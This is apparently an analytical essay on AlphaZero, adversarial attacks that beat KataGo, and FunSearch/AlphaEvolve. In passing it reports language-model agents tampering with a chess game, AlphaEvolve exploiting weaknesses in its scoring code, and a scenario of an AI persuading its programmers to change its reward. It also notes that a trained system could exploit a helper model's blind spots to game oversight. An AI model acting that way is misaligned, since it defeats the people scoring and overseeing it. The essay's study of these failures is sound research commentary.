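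One surviving concept involves an indirect bishop move. A grandmaster chose to move the bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn in front of its king, and then retreated it to the same square. This apparent waste of a move weakens Black's king just enough for White to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop a few moves later and come out better. Without the pawn move, the sacrifice would lose.

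Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn such concepts. Each attempted a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's answers, and attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
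| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. This is encouraging but far from conclusive, because the study had only four participants and no comparison group that studied unrelated puzzles. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may simply have learned to look for strange moves, although they think this is less likely with such experienced players.

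The experiment also gives a rough idea of how well experts can anticipate a program that plays better than they do. Even after studying AlphaZero's answers, four of the best players in the world chose its move in fewer than half of the new puzzles. The researchers had picked these positions because they contained unfamiliar ideas, so the players would presumably match AlphaZero more often in ordinary games.

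### How people's play changed

If people learn from a program, moves that once surprised them become predictable. The best long-run evidence comes from Go. In *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, Beheim (2025) analyzed 118,348 games played between people from 1600 to 2024. He mainly measured how much the mix of opening moves, meaning the first two moves of each game, changed from one period to the next.

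The change in openings spiked in 2018, two years after AlphaGo beat Lee, and then returned to its earlier level. No new families of openings appeared. Openings had changed much more in the early twentieth century, when players abandoned ones that had dominated for generations. Beheim concludes that AI's influence on openings has been incremental.

Comparing only the first two moves would miss a change like AlphaGo's move 37, so Beheim also compared a sample of games over their first 50 moves. Again, existing groups had expanded somewhat, but no new ones had appeared. However, a 2023 study by Shin and colleagues, which Beheim summarizes, found that the novelty and quality of human moves rose markedly between 2018 and 2021. Both results could be true if players mostly kept their familiar openings but changed how they continued them.

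Programs that learned without human games also settled on many of the openings people already used. Beheim takes this as a sign that centuries of human play had found good answers. In chess, McGrath and colleagues saw a similar overlap, though AlphaZero played a wider variety of first moves than people do. The rules of these games seem to lead different learners to some of the same solutions. A learner with no human data may be less alien than one would expect, at least when it plays on the same board with the same definition of success.

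### Why AlphaZero's clean record may not carry over

AlphaZero sometimes lost, so its record provides some evidence about error, but much less about other kinds of unintended behavior.

AlphaZero could not act outside the game because it could choose only from a fixed set of moves. In chess, the network chose among 4,672 codes, each combining a starting square with a type of movement, and the program set the probability of every illegal move to zero.

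The computer scientist Stuart Russell discusses this limit in his book *Human Compatible* (2019), using AlphaGo as the example. AlphaGo's world consists only of a board with 361 points. It has no information about the computer it runs on or the code that decides who won, and placing a stone changes only the board, so it cannot tamper with its own reward. Russell warns that this safety depends on an artificial separation between program and world, and on the program's limited intelligence. He imagines a far more capable version that infers the existence of its programmers, communicates with them through patterns of stones and persuades them to change its reward.

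AlphaZero reached superhuman strength without access to anything beyond the board, which is a good argument for keeping other powerful systems behind similarly narrow interfaces where their tasks permit it. Russell's scenario also requires a program that reasons about the world outside the game, and AlphaZero's network receives only the last eight positions and a few facts about the rules, such as whether castling is still allowed. But many useful tasks require access to files or networks, and language-model agents with such access have since tampered with a chess game to avoid losing it.

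AlphaZero had almost no opportunity for specification gaming, because its score was the game's own definition of winning. Most real tasks lack such a definition, so their designers have to use an approximate measure of success.

AlphaZero's training score was slightly inexact, however, because Silver and colleagues stopped chess games that exceeded a maximum length and counted them as draws. A losing program could therefore have raised its result from −1 to 0 by dragging the game out, as large a gain as turning a draw into a win. Silver and colleagues mention no such stalling, but this is only weak evidence that a small gap in the score need not lead to exploitation. A strong opponent would usually win before the limit, and they do not describe looking for the behavior.

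Like board games, some other tasks have nearly exact scores. For example, a computer can check every step of a formal mathematical proof. AlphaZero's record is more relevant to such tasks than to those in which people judge whether a result looks good.

AlphaZero's sacrifices surprised grandmasters, but the program had presumably met similar ones many times in the 44 million chess games it played against itself. Because the positions in its games against Stockfish were much like those in its training, the games could not show how it would behave in an unfamiliar situation. This also limits their value as evidence about goal misgeneralization, which appears only when conditions change.

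Chess has about 10 to the power of 47 possible positions, according to *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on game-playing programs. AlphaZero trained on fewer than 3 billion, counting repeats, so most of the exact positions in the middle of its match games must have been new to it. It still played them well, which means it had learned something more general than a list of answers.

AlphaZero also won matches that began from common human openings and from positions used in the 2016 computer championship. McGourty notes that it looked more vulnerable when playing Black from the championship positions. Unfamiliarity with those positions may have contributed, but Black normally starts at a slight disadvantage, which some of them may have increased.

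These tests differed only slightly from AlphaZero's training. The rules stayed the same, and Stockfish tried to win by playing good chess, not by steering toward positions that self-play rarely produces. Silver and colleagues wrote in 2018 that AI systems often fail when a task changes even slightly. A harder test would be an opponent trained to find situations that a self-taught program handles badly.

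## Weaknesses found in superhuman Go programs from 2022

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained such an opponent against KataGo, which learns by self-play and was then the strongest publicly available Go program. This opponent, which they call the adversary, ranked about as high as a novice on a public server. Yet it won 97 percent of its games against KataGo when KataGo was set to play much better than the best humans.

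### Training an opponent to find weaknesses

The researchers had a much smaller network, the adversary, start from random settings and play against a fixed version of KataGo. They trained it only on its own moves, since they wanted it to beat KataGo, not imitate it. A self-taught program's tree search uses its own network to predict its opponent's replies, because in training the opponent is a copy of itself. The researchers changed the adversary's search to use KataGo's network for KataGo's turns. This required running that network on any position, but not seeing its internal settings. During games, the adversary could only place stones or pass.

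The researchers first trained the adversary against an early version of KataGo that played without search, because an adversary that lost every game would learn little. They moved on to a stronger version whenever the adversary won often enough. By the end, KataGo was running 131,072 simulations per move.

The first weakness concerned the end of the game, when both players pass. People then agree on which stones are doomed and remove them. The computer rules that KataGo had mostly trained on leave many of these stones on the board, where they can stop the surrounding area from counting as territory. The adversary secured one corner, scattered stones through KataGo's area and passed. KataGo, whose network predicted a win by 135 points on average, passed too and lost by 86. This worked in 99.9 percent of games when KataGo played without search, but stopped working when it used 32 simulations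 per move. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failures Modes* (2023), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, reports that some Go players doubted this was a real weakness because KataGo would have won under human rules.

Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. They trained a new adversary against the patched program, and it found a weakness that can also be exploited under human rules.

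### The loop that KataGo misjudges

The new adversary gets KataGo to build a group of stones that forms a ring. It first places a few stones that look almost certain to be captured, and KataGo surrounds them. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring from the outside, fills its remaining liberties (the empty points next to it) and captures the whole ring at once. KataGo could usually escape by capturing the weak stones inside, which have few liberties themselves.

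In one game that Wang and colleagues analyze, KataGo's estimate of its winning chances passed 90 percent before move 10. The adversary began setting up the inner stones at move 20 and the encirclement at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with moves that a player with a few months' experience might have found. In the games KataGo lost, its estimate typically stayed above 99 percent until very late, often until one move before the capture.

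KataGo's creator, David Wu, has suggested an explanation. Information about liberties seems to spread through the network from stone to stone. In a ring, this information can travel all the way around, and the network cannot detect when it has returned to its starting point. The network may therefore count the same liberties several times, so that a ring with 4 liberties looks as safe as an ordinary group with 8 or 12.

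One experiment fits this idea. The researchers changed the color of a single stone to break a ring, which did not affect the best moves or the safety of any group. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. That shows the ring matters, but not that double counting is the reason. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says that people are not entirely sure why networks make this mistake, and that such groups were very rare in KataGo's training.

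### Search, compute and human imitators

Looking further ahead helped KataGo, but not by much. The adversary used only 600 simulations per move in all of these games.

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At 10 million simulations, a single move takes more than an hour on a high-end home computer. The researchers also gave KataGo 1 billion simulations in five positions where it had made a mistake with 1 million, and it chose a losing move in all five.

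Training the adversary took the equivalent of about 2,200 days on one V100 graphics chip. Training KataGo took at least 15,900, so the adversary needed at most about 14 percent as much computing. An earlier version of the adversary, trained with under 8 percent as much computing as KataGo, won 94 percent of its games against the patched KataGo running 4,096 simulations per move.

People can use the method too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned it by studying the adversary's games. Playing without a computer's help, he won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program that was the strongest on the KGS Go server. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start. A professional given that handicap would almost never lose to anyone.

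Other programs share the weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, both superhuman programs. Pelrine also beat Leela Zero, and other players have used the method against FineArt and Sai. Wang and colleagues summarize separate work in which Timbers and colleagues trained an opponent that won 65 percent of its Go games against a replica of AlphaZero running 800 simulations per move, which means that AlphaZero's own clean record also depended on which opponents it had played.

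### Three attempts at a defense

A commenter on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* asked whether KataGo had one or two bugs that more training could remove, or whether a new adversary would always find a new exploit. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this with three defenses in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024).

In December 2022, as a defense, KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its self-play games, at first 0.08 percent, from positions with looped groups. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 400 games against a version that used search. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47 percent of games against KataGo running 4,096 simulations per move. Tseng and colleagues attacked later versions and found new loop attacks and a "gift" attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones and needs to take one back, but can't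 because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position.

Their own defense took nine rounds. In each round they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. KataGo quickly learned to beat each adversary it had trained against, but rarely won every game. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them.

The last defense used a different network design. Wu had suggested that KataGo learns a local rule for judging groups that fails on large ones, because most of its layers combine information from neighboring points. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program by self-play with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

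New adversaries beat all three:

| Defense | Program's simulations per move | New adversary's wins | Adversary's compute as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looped positions in training (December 2023), gift attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Looped positions in training (May 2024), loop attack | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds, adversary from the final round | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds, adversary trained separately | 512 | 81% | 5% |
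| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The last figure is so high because it includes the computing used for the original adversary, and because the transformer program had relatively little training. Adapting the adversary to the transformer program took less computing than training that program did.

The defenses made attacks harder. The separately trained adversary in the table won only 4 percent of games when KataGo used 4,096 simulations. But an amateur could avoid the losing mistakes virtually every time, and none of the defended programs could. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tried a network that mixes both designs. Tseng and colleagues describe it as more robust than a conventional network of similar size but still vulnerable.

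The answer to the commenter's question seems to be in between. Apart from the gift attack, nearly all the reliable exploits were variations on the loop, and KataGo's developer makes the same point about two of them in a comment on *Beyond the Board*. KataGo therefore does not appear to have many unrelated flaws. But a person who understands one loop can handle the rest, while training KataGo on some loops did not reliably help it with others.

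According to Wu's interview with Go Magic, KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, because its training includes many more examples. Wu still considers the underlying problem unsolved, since there are too many possible combinations to cover by hand. In 2026 KataGo also gained transformer networks, which misread complicated fights less often, according to AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*. No one seems to have published a test of these networks against newly trained adversaries, and the 2024 results are a reason to doubt that the new design is enough by itself to solve the problem.

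### A clean record and a sound policy

KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals and amateurs had used it for practice and analysis. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness before.

A clean record is good evidence about ordinary games. If a program fails in a proportion p of its games, the chance of n games without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, so 3,000 clean games would justify 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1 percent. But this assumes that future opponents resemble past ones. KataGo failed 97 percent of the time against an opponent trained to reach positions that earlier players rarely created. A clean record measures a program's average performance in the situations it has met, which isn't enough to show that its policy is sound in new ones.

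Developers already knew that Go programs sometimes miscounted the liberties of very large groups and misread ladders, which are long chases across the board that beginners learn early. These mistakes showed that the programs could miss simple things, but not that a novice-level player could beat them in almost every game.

The case provides much less evidence about whether output novelty causes misbehavior. KataGo's losing moves were errors, made in unfamiliar positions that its opponent had worked to create. KataGo helped build the rings, but it did so by surrounding weak stones, which is ordinary play. During tens of millions of self-play games, the moves it invented had rarely led to such positions.

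That last fact is only partly reassuring. Self-play tends to correct the weaknesses that a program's own new strategies expose, so the weaknesses that survive are those its play seldom reaches. A system that does most of its inventing after training would not have this protection.

The adversary is a better example of output novelty. It discovered a way of winning that nobody is known to have used before, which was what the researchers wanted. But its new moves were also unfamiliar inputs for KataGo. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes an attack that exploits this connection more directly by playing whichever legal move the target model rates as least likely.

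Opponents seem unlikely to find the loop weakness by accident, given how long it went unnoticed, but they can trigger the passing mistake that way. An older version of KataGo, playing without search, lost every game to an opponent that chose legal moves at random. Four simulations per move made it much harder for a random opponent to beat, so a little search was enough to protect against random play but not against a trained opponent.

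Other optimizing systems might find such weaknesses without anyone intending it. The Center for Human-Compatible AI points out that many plans for controlling advanced AI use a helper system to score the main system's behavior during training. If the helper has blind spots, the main system can earn a higher score by exploiting them than by doing its task, which would be specification gaming. Wang and colleagues did something similar on purpose when they trained an opponent to exploit KataGo's blind spots. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents a method called MADRID that, without training an opponent, finds settings in which game-playing agents fail.

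This matters more when the main system gets many attempts. The adversary that found the loop needed about a million games against a target that did not learn from its losses. A system in training might get that many attempts at a fixed helper, but a system that interacts with its overseer only occasionally would not. Retraining the helper during that training should make exploitation harder, although nine rounds of retraining did not stop it in Go.

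## FunSearch and AlphaEvolve: discovering algorithms with language models, 2023 to 2026

A computer can quickly score proposed solutions to some open problems in mathematics and computing, much as the rules of a board game settle who has won, even when nobody knows how to find the best solution. In 2023 Google DeepMind used a language model to work on such problems in a system called FunSearch, short for searching in the function space. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) reports that FunSearch found solutions better than any known before.

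### How FunSearch rewrites a function

The user of FunSearch supplies an evaluator and a simple program that attempts the problem. Most of that program, the skeleton, stays fixed. FunSearch rewrites only one short function inside it, the part that makes the important decisions, by repeating four steps:

1. FunSearch picks two versions of the function from its database and puts them in a prompt, the lower-scoring one first. After them it adds the opening line of a third version, with nothing underneath.
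2. A language model writes the rest of the third version. Romera-Paredes and colleagues used Codey, a Google model for writing code, and gave it no extra training on their problems.
3. The evaluator runs the program with the new function and scores the result. It discards programs that take too long, use too much memory or produce invalid output.
4. The remaining programs go into the database, where FunSearch can pick them for later prompts.

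The process took about a million samples from the model. Most were of little use, but the evaluator could reject bad ones cheaply.

When FunSearch picks a program for a prompt, it favors high scores. It groups programs with identical results and chooses a group with score s with probability proportional to exp(s/T), where a lower temperature T makes the preference stronger. If T is 5, a group that scores 10 points more than another is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely to be chosen. Within a group, FunSearch favors shorter programs.

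A search that always builds on its best programs can get stuck on one approach. FunSearch therefore divides its database into separate populations, called islands. Every four hours it empties the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each with the best program from a surviving island.

The language model's task hardly changes during the search. It receives two short functions and writes a third, which is an ordinary request for a model trained on code. FunSearch can therefore produce novel outputs from inputs with little novelty, although its later prompts contain code that it produced itself.

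### Cap sets, by hand and by program

FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets. A cap set is a set of points whose coordinates are each 0, 1 or 2, with no three points in a line. Three different points are in a line if, for every coordinate, their three values add up to a multiple of 3. In two dimensions, the lines are the rows, columns and diagonals of a 3-by-3 grid, plus lines that leave the grid on one side and come back on the other, such as (0,1), (1,2) and (2,0). The problem is to find the largest cap set in a given number of dimensions.

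The two-dimensional case is small enough to do by hand:

- Start with (0,0) and (0,1). The third point on their line is (0,2), so that point is now forbidden.
- Add (1,0). It forms a line with (0,0) and (2,0), and another with (0,1) and (2,2), so those two points are forbidden as well.
- Add (1,1). Its lines with the three earlier points forbid (2,2) again, (2,1) and (1,2).

The set now has four points, and the other five are all forbidden. No other choice of points could have reached five. A cap set can have at most two points in a column, so five points would have to be split among the three columns as two, two and one, with one point, P, alone in its column. Four lines run through P. One is its column, so the other four points must lie on the remaining three. At least two of them must share one of those lines with P, which makes three in a line.

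FunSearch automates the choice of points with a priority function, which gives every point a number. The skeleton goes through the points from the highest number to the lowest and adds each one that does not complete a line. In two dimensions any priority function works, because three points that are not in a line rule out exactly three others, so there is always a fourth to add.

The order in which the skeleton considers the 6,561 points in eight dimensions greatly affects the size of the cap set it builds. If every point has the same priority and the skeleton takes them in numerical order, it selects the 256 points that have no 2 among their coordinates. The largest cap set known before FunSearch had 496 points. FunSearch started from a constant priority function and found one that produces a cap set of 512 points.

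Only 4 of 140 runs found a 512-point cap set. The earlier record had combined cap sets from lower dimensions in a complicated way, and FunSearch received no instructions about how to do that. It produced a readable program, not just a list of 512 points. The researchers simplified the program by hand into an explicit construction, which shares some properties with a famous 112-point cap set in six dimensions.

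### Better bounds and fuller bins

Mathematicians also want to know how fast the largest cap sets grow as the number of dimensions n increases. If cₙ is the size of the largest cap set in n dimensions, the capacity C is the smallest number that cₙ^(1/n) never exceeds. The four-point cap set in two dimensions shows that C is at least √4 = 2, and the 512-point cap set in eight dimensions raises this lower bound to about 2.18.

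That was not enough for a record, because other methods had already shown that C is at least 2.2180. These methods use admissible sets, which are recipes for combining small cap sets into much larger ones. FunSearch found an admissible set that raised the bound to 2.2184. The researchers read the program and noticed that it treated the 12 coordinates as four groups of three, and that rotating the three coordinates within any group left the set unchanged. They restricted FunSearch to sets with this kind of symmetry, which made the search much smaller, and the bound rose to 2.2202.

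The small gain compounds with every dimension, so 2.2202ⁿ is about 2.7 times as large as 2.2180ⁿ in 1,000 dimensions. The true capacity could still be much higher, since the best upper bound that Romera-Paredes and colleagues cite is 2.756.

FunSearch also worked on bin packing, a practical problem in which items of different sizes arrive one at a time and a program has to put each into a bin immediately, using as few bins as possible. A common rule, first fit, uses the first bin with enough room. Best fit uses the bin that will have the least room left over. FunSearch started from best fit and improved it. The table shows what percentage more bins each method used than a theoretical minimum.

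| Test data | First fit | Best fit | FunSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmark, smallest problems | 6.42 | 5.81 | 5.30 |
| Standard benchmark, largest problems | 5.23 | 4.94 | 2.47 |
| Simulated workloads, 5,000 items | 4.23 | 3.98 | 0.68 |
| Simulated workloads, 100,000 items | 4.00 | 3.79 | 0.03 |

FunSearch's rules avoid leaving small gaps. Suppose an item of size 40 arrives when one bin has 45 units of space and another has 80. Best fit puts the item in the first bin and leaves a gap of 5, which may never be filled. FunSearch's rules typically put an item in the tighter bin only when the fit is almost exact, so they would probably use the second bin and leave a useful space of 40.

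Romera-Paredes and colleagues describe no unintended behavior in their main text or methods, apart from plain errors in which programs failed to run properly. There was not much room for specification gaming. In the cap set problem, the skeleton checks every point before adding it, so a poor priority function can produce a small cap set, but the set will still be valid. In bin packing, a rule might have suited only the problems used during the search, but the rules for the standard benchmark did even better on larger problems than on problems of the size used to evolve them.

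Out-of-scope action is harder to rule out for FunSearch than for a chess program, which can only name a move, because FunSearch writes Python functions that can, in principle, do more than return a number. But nothing in its tasks would have rewarded that, so the lack of recorded out-of-scope actions is weak evidence about systems with more freedom and greater rewards for such actions.

### What AlphaEvolve changed

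AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, keeps the same basic loop. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, compare the two systems:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What it rewrites | One function, up to 10–20 lines | A whole file, up to hundreds of lines |
| Time to evaluate a program | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many specialized chips at once |
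| Samples from the language model | Millions | Thousands |
| Language models | Small, with no gain from larger ones | The strongest available |
| Information in the prompt | Earlier programs | Earlier programs, results, instructions and research papers |
| Scores | One | Several at once |

The user marks the parts of the code that AlphaEvolve may change. Two Gemini models then propose edits, each of which specifies existing lines and their replacements. The smaller model produces many ideas quickly, and the larger model occasionally contributes a better idea. To save time, the evaluator can try a new program on easy tests first and run the harder tests only if it does well.

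AlphaEvolve can optimize several scores at once, even when the user cares about only one. Novikov and colleagues found that this often improved that one score, perhaps because programs that do well on different scores give the language model more varied examples. The user can also ask a language model to grade programs on qualities that are hard to define in code, such as simplicity.

In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, written soon after the system's release, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2025) calls the drop from millions of samples to thousands remarkable and unexpected. He is less convinced by the developers' statement that AlphaEvolve can work in any programming language, because he has seen no experiments outside Python. But Google DeepMind does describe one in Verilog, a language for designing chips.

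These changes made AlphaEvolve more useful but loosened the restrictions that had protected FunSearch. A program of several hundred lines can earn points in more ways than a function that only ranks candidates, and AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited weaknesses in its scoring code.

### Multiplying matrices with 48 multiplications

AlphaEvolve's most famous discovery is a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices (grids of numbers). Each of the 16 numbers in the result is a sum of four products, so the standard method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method for 2-by-2 matrices that takes 7 multiplications instead of 8. A 4-by-4 matrix can be treated as a 2-by-2 arrangement of 2-by-2 blocks, so using Strassen's method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

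AlphaEvolve found a method for multiplying 4-by-4 matrices that uses 48 multiplications and also works for complex numbers. Each entry of a 4-by-4 matrix can itself be a large block, so the saving over 49 multiplications grows as the method is repeated within the blocks. Repeating a method that uses m multiplications takes about n^(log₄ m) steps to multiply n-by-n matrices. The exponent is 2.807 for 49 multiplications and 2.792 for 48.

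Shmuel Winograd's 1968 method also needs only 48 multiplications, since it uses n³/2 + n², which is 32 + 16 when n is 4. But it requires that a × b equals b × a, which is generally not true of matrices, so it cannot be repeated on blocks of a larger matrix. DeepMind's earlier system AlphaTensor had found a repeatable method with 47 multiplications, but only for arithmetic with 0 and 1. For ordinary numbers, no repeatable method had improved on Strassen's 49 in 56 years.

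AlphaEvolve found the new method indirectly, by making 15 rounds of edits to a standard optimization program, which adjusts a list of numbers until they encode a valid method. Some edits added random noise to help the program explore, while others pushed the numbers toward whole and half values. The evaluator rounded the numbers to whole or half values before checking them, which guaranteed an exact answer. The same approach improved the record for 13 other matrix sizes.

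Davis doubted that the 48-multiplication method had much practical value. It used complex numbers even when the matrices contained only real ones, and one complex multiplication takes three real ones, so multiplying real matrices would take somewhere between 50 and 144 real multiplications. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2025) soon solved this problem with a version that uses only fractions. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (Dumas, 2026) then gave a version with better numerical accuracy. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* lists 48 multiplications as the best result and finding a method with 47 as an unsolved problem.

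Davis pointed out that theorists already had methods for very large matrices with an exponent of about 2.37, though these are too complicated to use in practice. Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026) later lowered the best upper bound on the exponent from 2.371339 to 2.371177 in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*. About 60 percent of the gain came from an optimization method that the researchers designed, and the rest came from AlphaEvolve's changes to it. Andreas Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that OpenAI published a still faster method in October 2026 and, in November, an AI-generated proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4, or 2.25.

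### From Google's data centers to power grids

AlphaEvolve's practical results began inside Google. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes several:

- A rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers on average 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing resources. It had been running for more than a year by the time of the announcement.
- A change to a chip design removed unnecessary bits from a circuit that multiplies matrices. The new circuit had to pass checks that it still computed the same results.
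- A better way of dividing up large matrix multiplications made one part of Gemini's training code 23 percent faster and cut total training time by 1 percent. That part must therefore have taken up only about a twentieth of the training time.
- Changes to low-level code made one implementation of attention, a central operation in language models, up to 32.5 percent faster.

Gemini is also the model that AlphaEvolve uses, so the system slightly sped up the training of its own successors.

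A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported uses in many more fields:

| Field | Reported result |
|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 30 percent fewer errors in detecting genetic variants |
| Power grids | A model found workable solutions to a planning problem in over 88 percent of cases, up from 14 percent |
| Quantum computing | Circuits with a tenth of the error of earlier ones |
| Databases | 20 percent less unnecessary writing of data in Google's Spanner system |
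| Delivery routes | 10.4 percent better routing for the company FM Logistic |
| Molecular simulation | About four times the speed for the company Schrödinger |

By then Google's engineers regularly used AlphaEvolve to design AI chips. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, described one of the circuits as "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went directly into the next generation of chips. AlphaEvolve is now also on general sale through Google Cloud, according to the Google engineer Laurynas Tamulevičius.

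The company reported these figures for projects that went well, and they do not show how often AlphaEvolve failed or how well a simpler method would have done. They do show that its discoveries are used outside the laboratory, where mistakes can do harm. A scheduling rule that saves resources on average could still delay an important job, whereas a bad cap set harms nobody. Google DeepMind notes that the scheduling rule is short, readable code, which makes its behavior easier to predict and correct.

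### Sixty-seven mathematical problems

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest test of AlphaEvolve's mathematical ability, on 67 problems from several areas of mathematics. Two DeepMind researchers and two university mathematicians, including the Fields medalist Terence Tao, ran the test. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, AlphaEvolve slightly improved the best known result on 23 of the problems, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other 8.

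The researchers used AlphaEvolve in two ways. In search mode, it evolves programs that look for a good solution to one case, such as the best packing of 11 shapes. Each program receives the best solution so far and a fixed amount of time, perhaps 100 seconds, to improve on it. One slow and expensive request to a language model can therefore produce a program that makes millions of attempts, each needing little computation. Programs that explore widely tend to score best early in a run, and later ones make fine adjustments. The resulting solution may be excellent, but the programs that found it are often hard to interpret.

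In generalizer mode, AlphaEvolve has to write one program that solves the problem for every size. The evaluator tests the program on a range of sizes, which rewards general patterns. Such a program is harder to find, but it can give mathematicians a formula to prove. Showing AlphaEvolve less data sometimes helped, because it was more likely to find a pattern that held for larger sizes when it was given good solutions only for small ones.

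Generalizer mode produced new results on Kakeya sets, which contain a complete line in every direction. The researchers worked in finite spaces, where each coordinate takes one of p values and p is a prime number. For three dimensions and primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, AlphaEvolve found Kakeya sets with at most

p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points. When p is 13, that is 697 of the 2,197 points in the space. The best earlier bound had the same first two terms, so the improvement lies entirely in the small remainder.

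Another AI system, Deep Think, then proved that the construction works and derived the formula for its size. A third, AlphaProof, turned the argument into a proof that a computer can check. The proof in four dimensions was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the researchers had to check it themselves.

Human guidance made a large difference. In one experiment, the researchers asked AlphaEvolve for small Nikodym sets in a two-dimensional space with q² points. A set is Nikodym if every point of the space has a line through it that lies entirely in the set, except perhaps for the point itself. At first, AlphaEvolve's sets left out only about q log q points. The researchers then told it that a set could leave out about q^1.5 points, without explaining how to build one. It immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of that number, and it eventually matched the known result.

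Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when an expert on the problem used it. Preparing a problem usually took no more than a few hours, but steering the system well could take far longer. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who worked for many months to find the constraints and rewards that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

### How new were the discoveries?

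Both systems produced output novelty, since their results beat earlier records. Romera-Paredes and colleagues argue that such results are new because a language model could not have retrieved them from its training data. But a record shows only that nobody had published a better answer, not that people would never have considered the method behind it.

Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve excels at constructions that were "already within reach of current mathematics" but undiscovered because finding the right combination of standard ideas would have taken too much work. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need deep new insights. That judgment does not extend to AI in general, since other AI systems proved several major conjectures in 2026.

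AlphaEvolve's four-dimensional Kakeya construction turned out to be identical to a published one except in one three-dimensional slice, where it was still fairly similar. The researchers had not given AlphaEvolve that publication, although it might have been in the training data of its language models. Javier Gómez-Serrano told Quanta Magazine that an expert could have obtained any one of the study's results in a few months. AlphaEvolve took a day or two for each, and the people using it often weren't specialists.

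Davis raised similar doubts about AlphaEvolve's result on the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping. In 11 dimensions AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593, beating the record of 592. Mathematicians had set that record by studying symmetries and extending an existing optimization method, and Davis suspected that their work was more likely to lead to further discoveries. Davis also complained that Google DeepMind had published the problems on which AlphaEvolve set records but not the others. The study of 67 problems reported failures too, which largely resolved that complaint.

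*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) examined whether AlphaEvolve's evolutionary search accounts for its results. It tested two much simpler methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's problems, spending $20 on each. In the first method, a language model writes many programs independently and the best one is kept. In the second, the model writes a batch of programs, sees a random selection of those that ran successfully, and writes another batch. Neither method favors high-scoring programs during the search.

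The method with successive batches matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published result on four of the nine problems. It did far worse on the kissing number, reaching only 438 spheres. The comparison is uneven because AlphaEvolve probably had a larger budget and more expert advice, while the simple methods used a newer generation of Gemini. More elaborate rivals have also caught up on many problems. The open-source system in *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

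Gideoni and colleagues found that the way people set up a problem mattered more than the search method. One of the nine problems asks for the lowest possible value of a quantity. AlphaEvolve and all the methods they tested lowered the record from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When the researchers rewrote the problem so that the search could consider a wider class of functions, every method they tested reached 0.3482, a further improvement almost 20 times as large as the first.

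The search also seems less inventive when its individual edits are examined. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) analyzed 121 runs of four open-source systems similar to AlphaEvolve, but not AlphaEvolve itself. The most common kind of edit adjusted numerical settings. Changes to a program's structure were rarer but more likely to raise its score. In a typical run, about 30 percent of the lines added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier.

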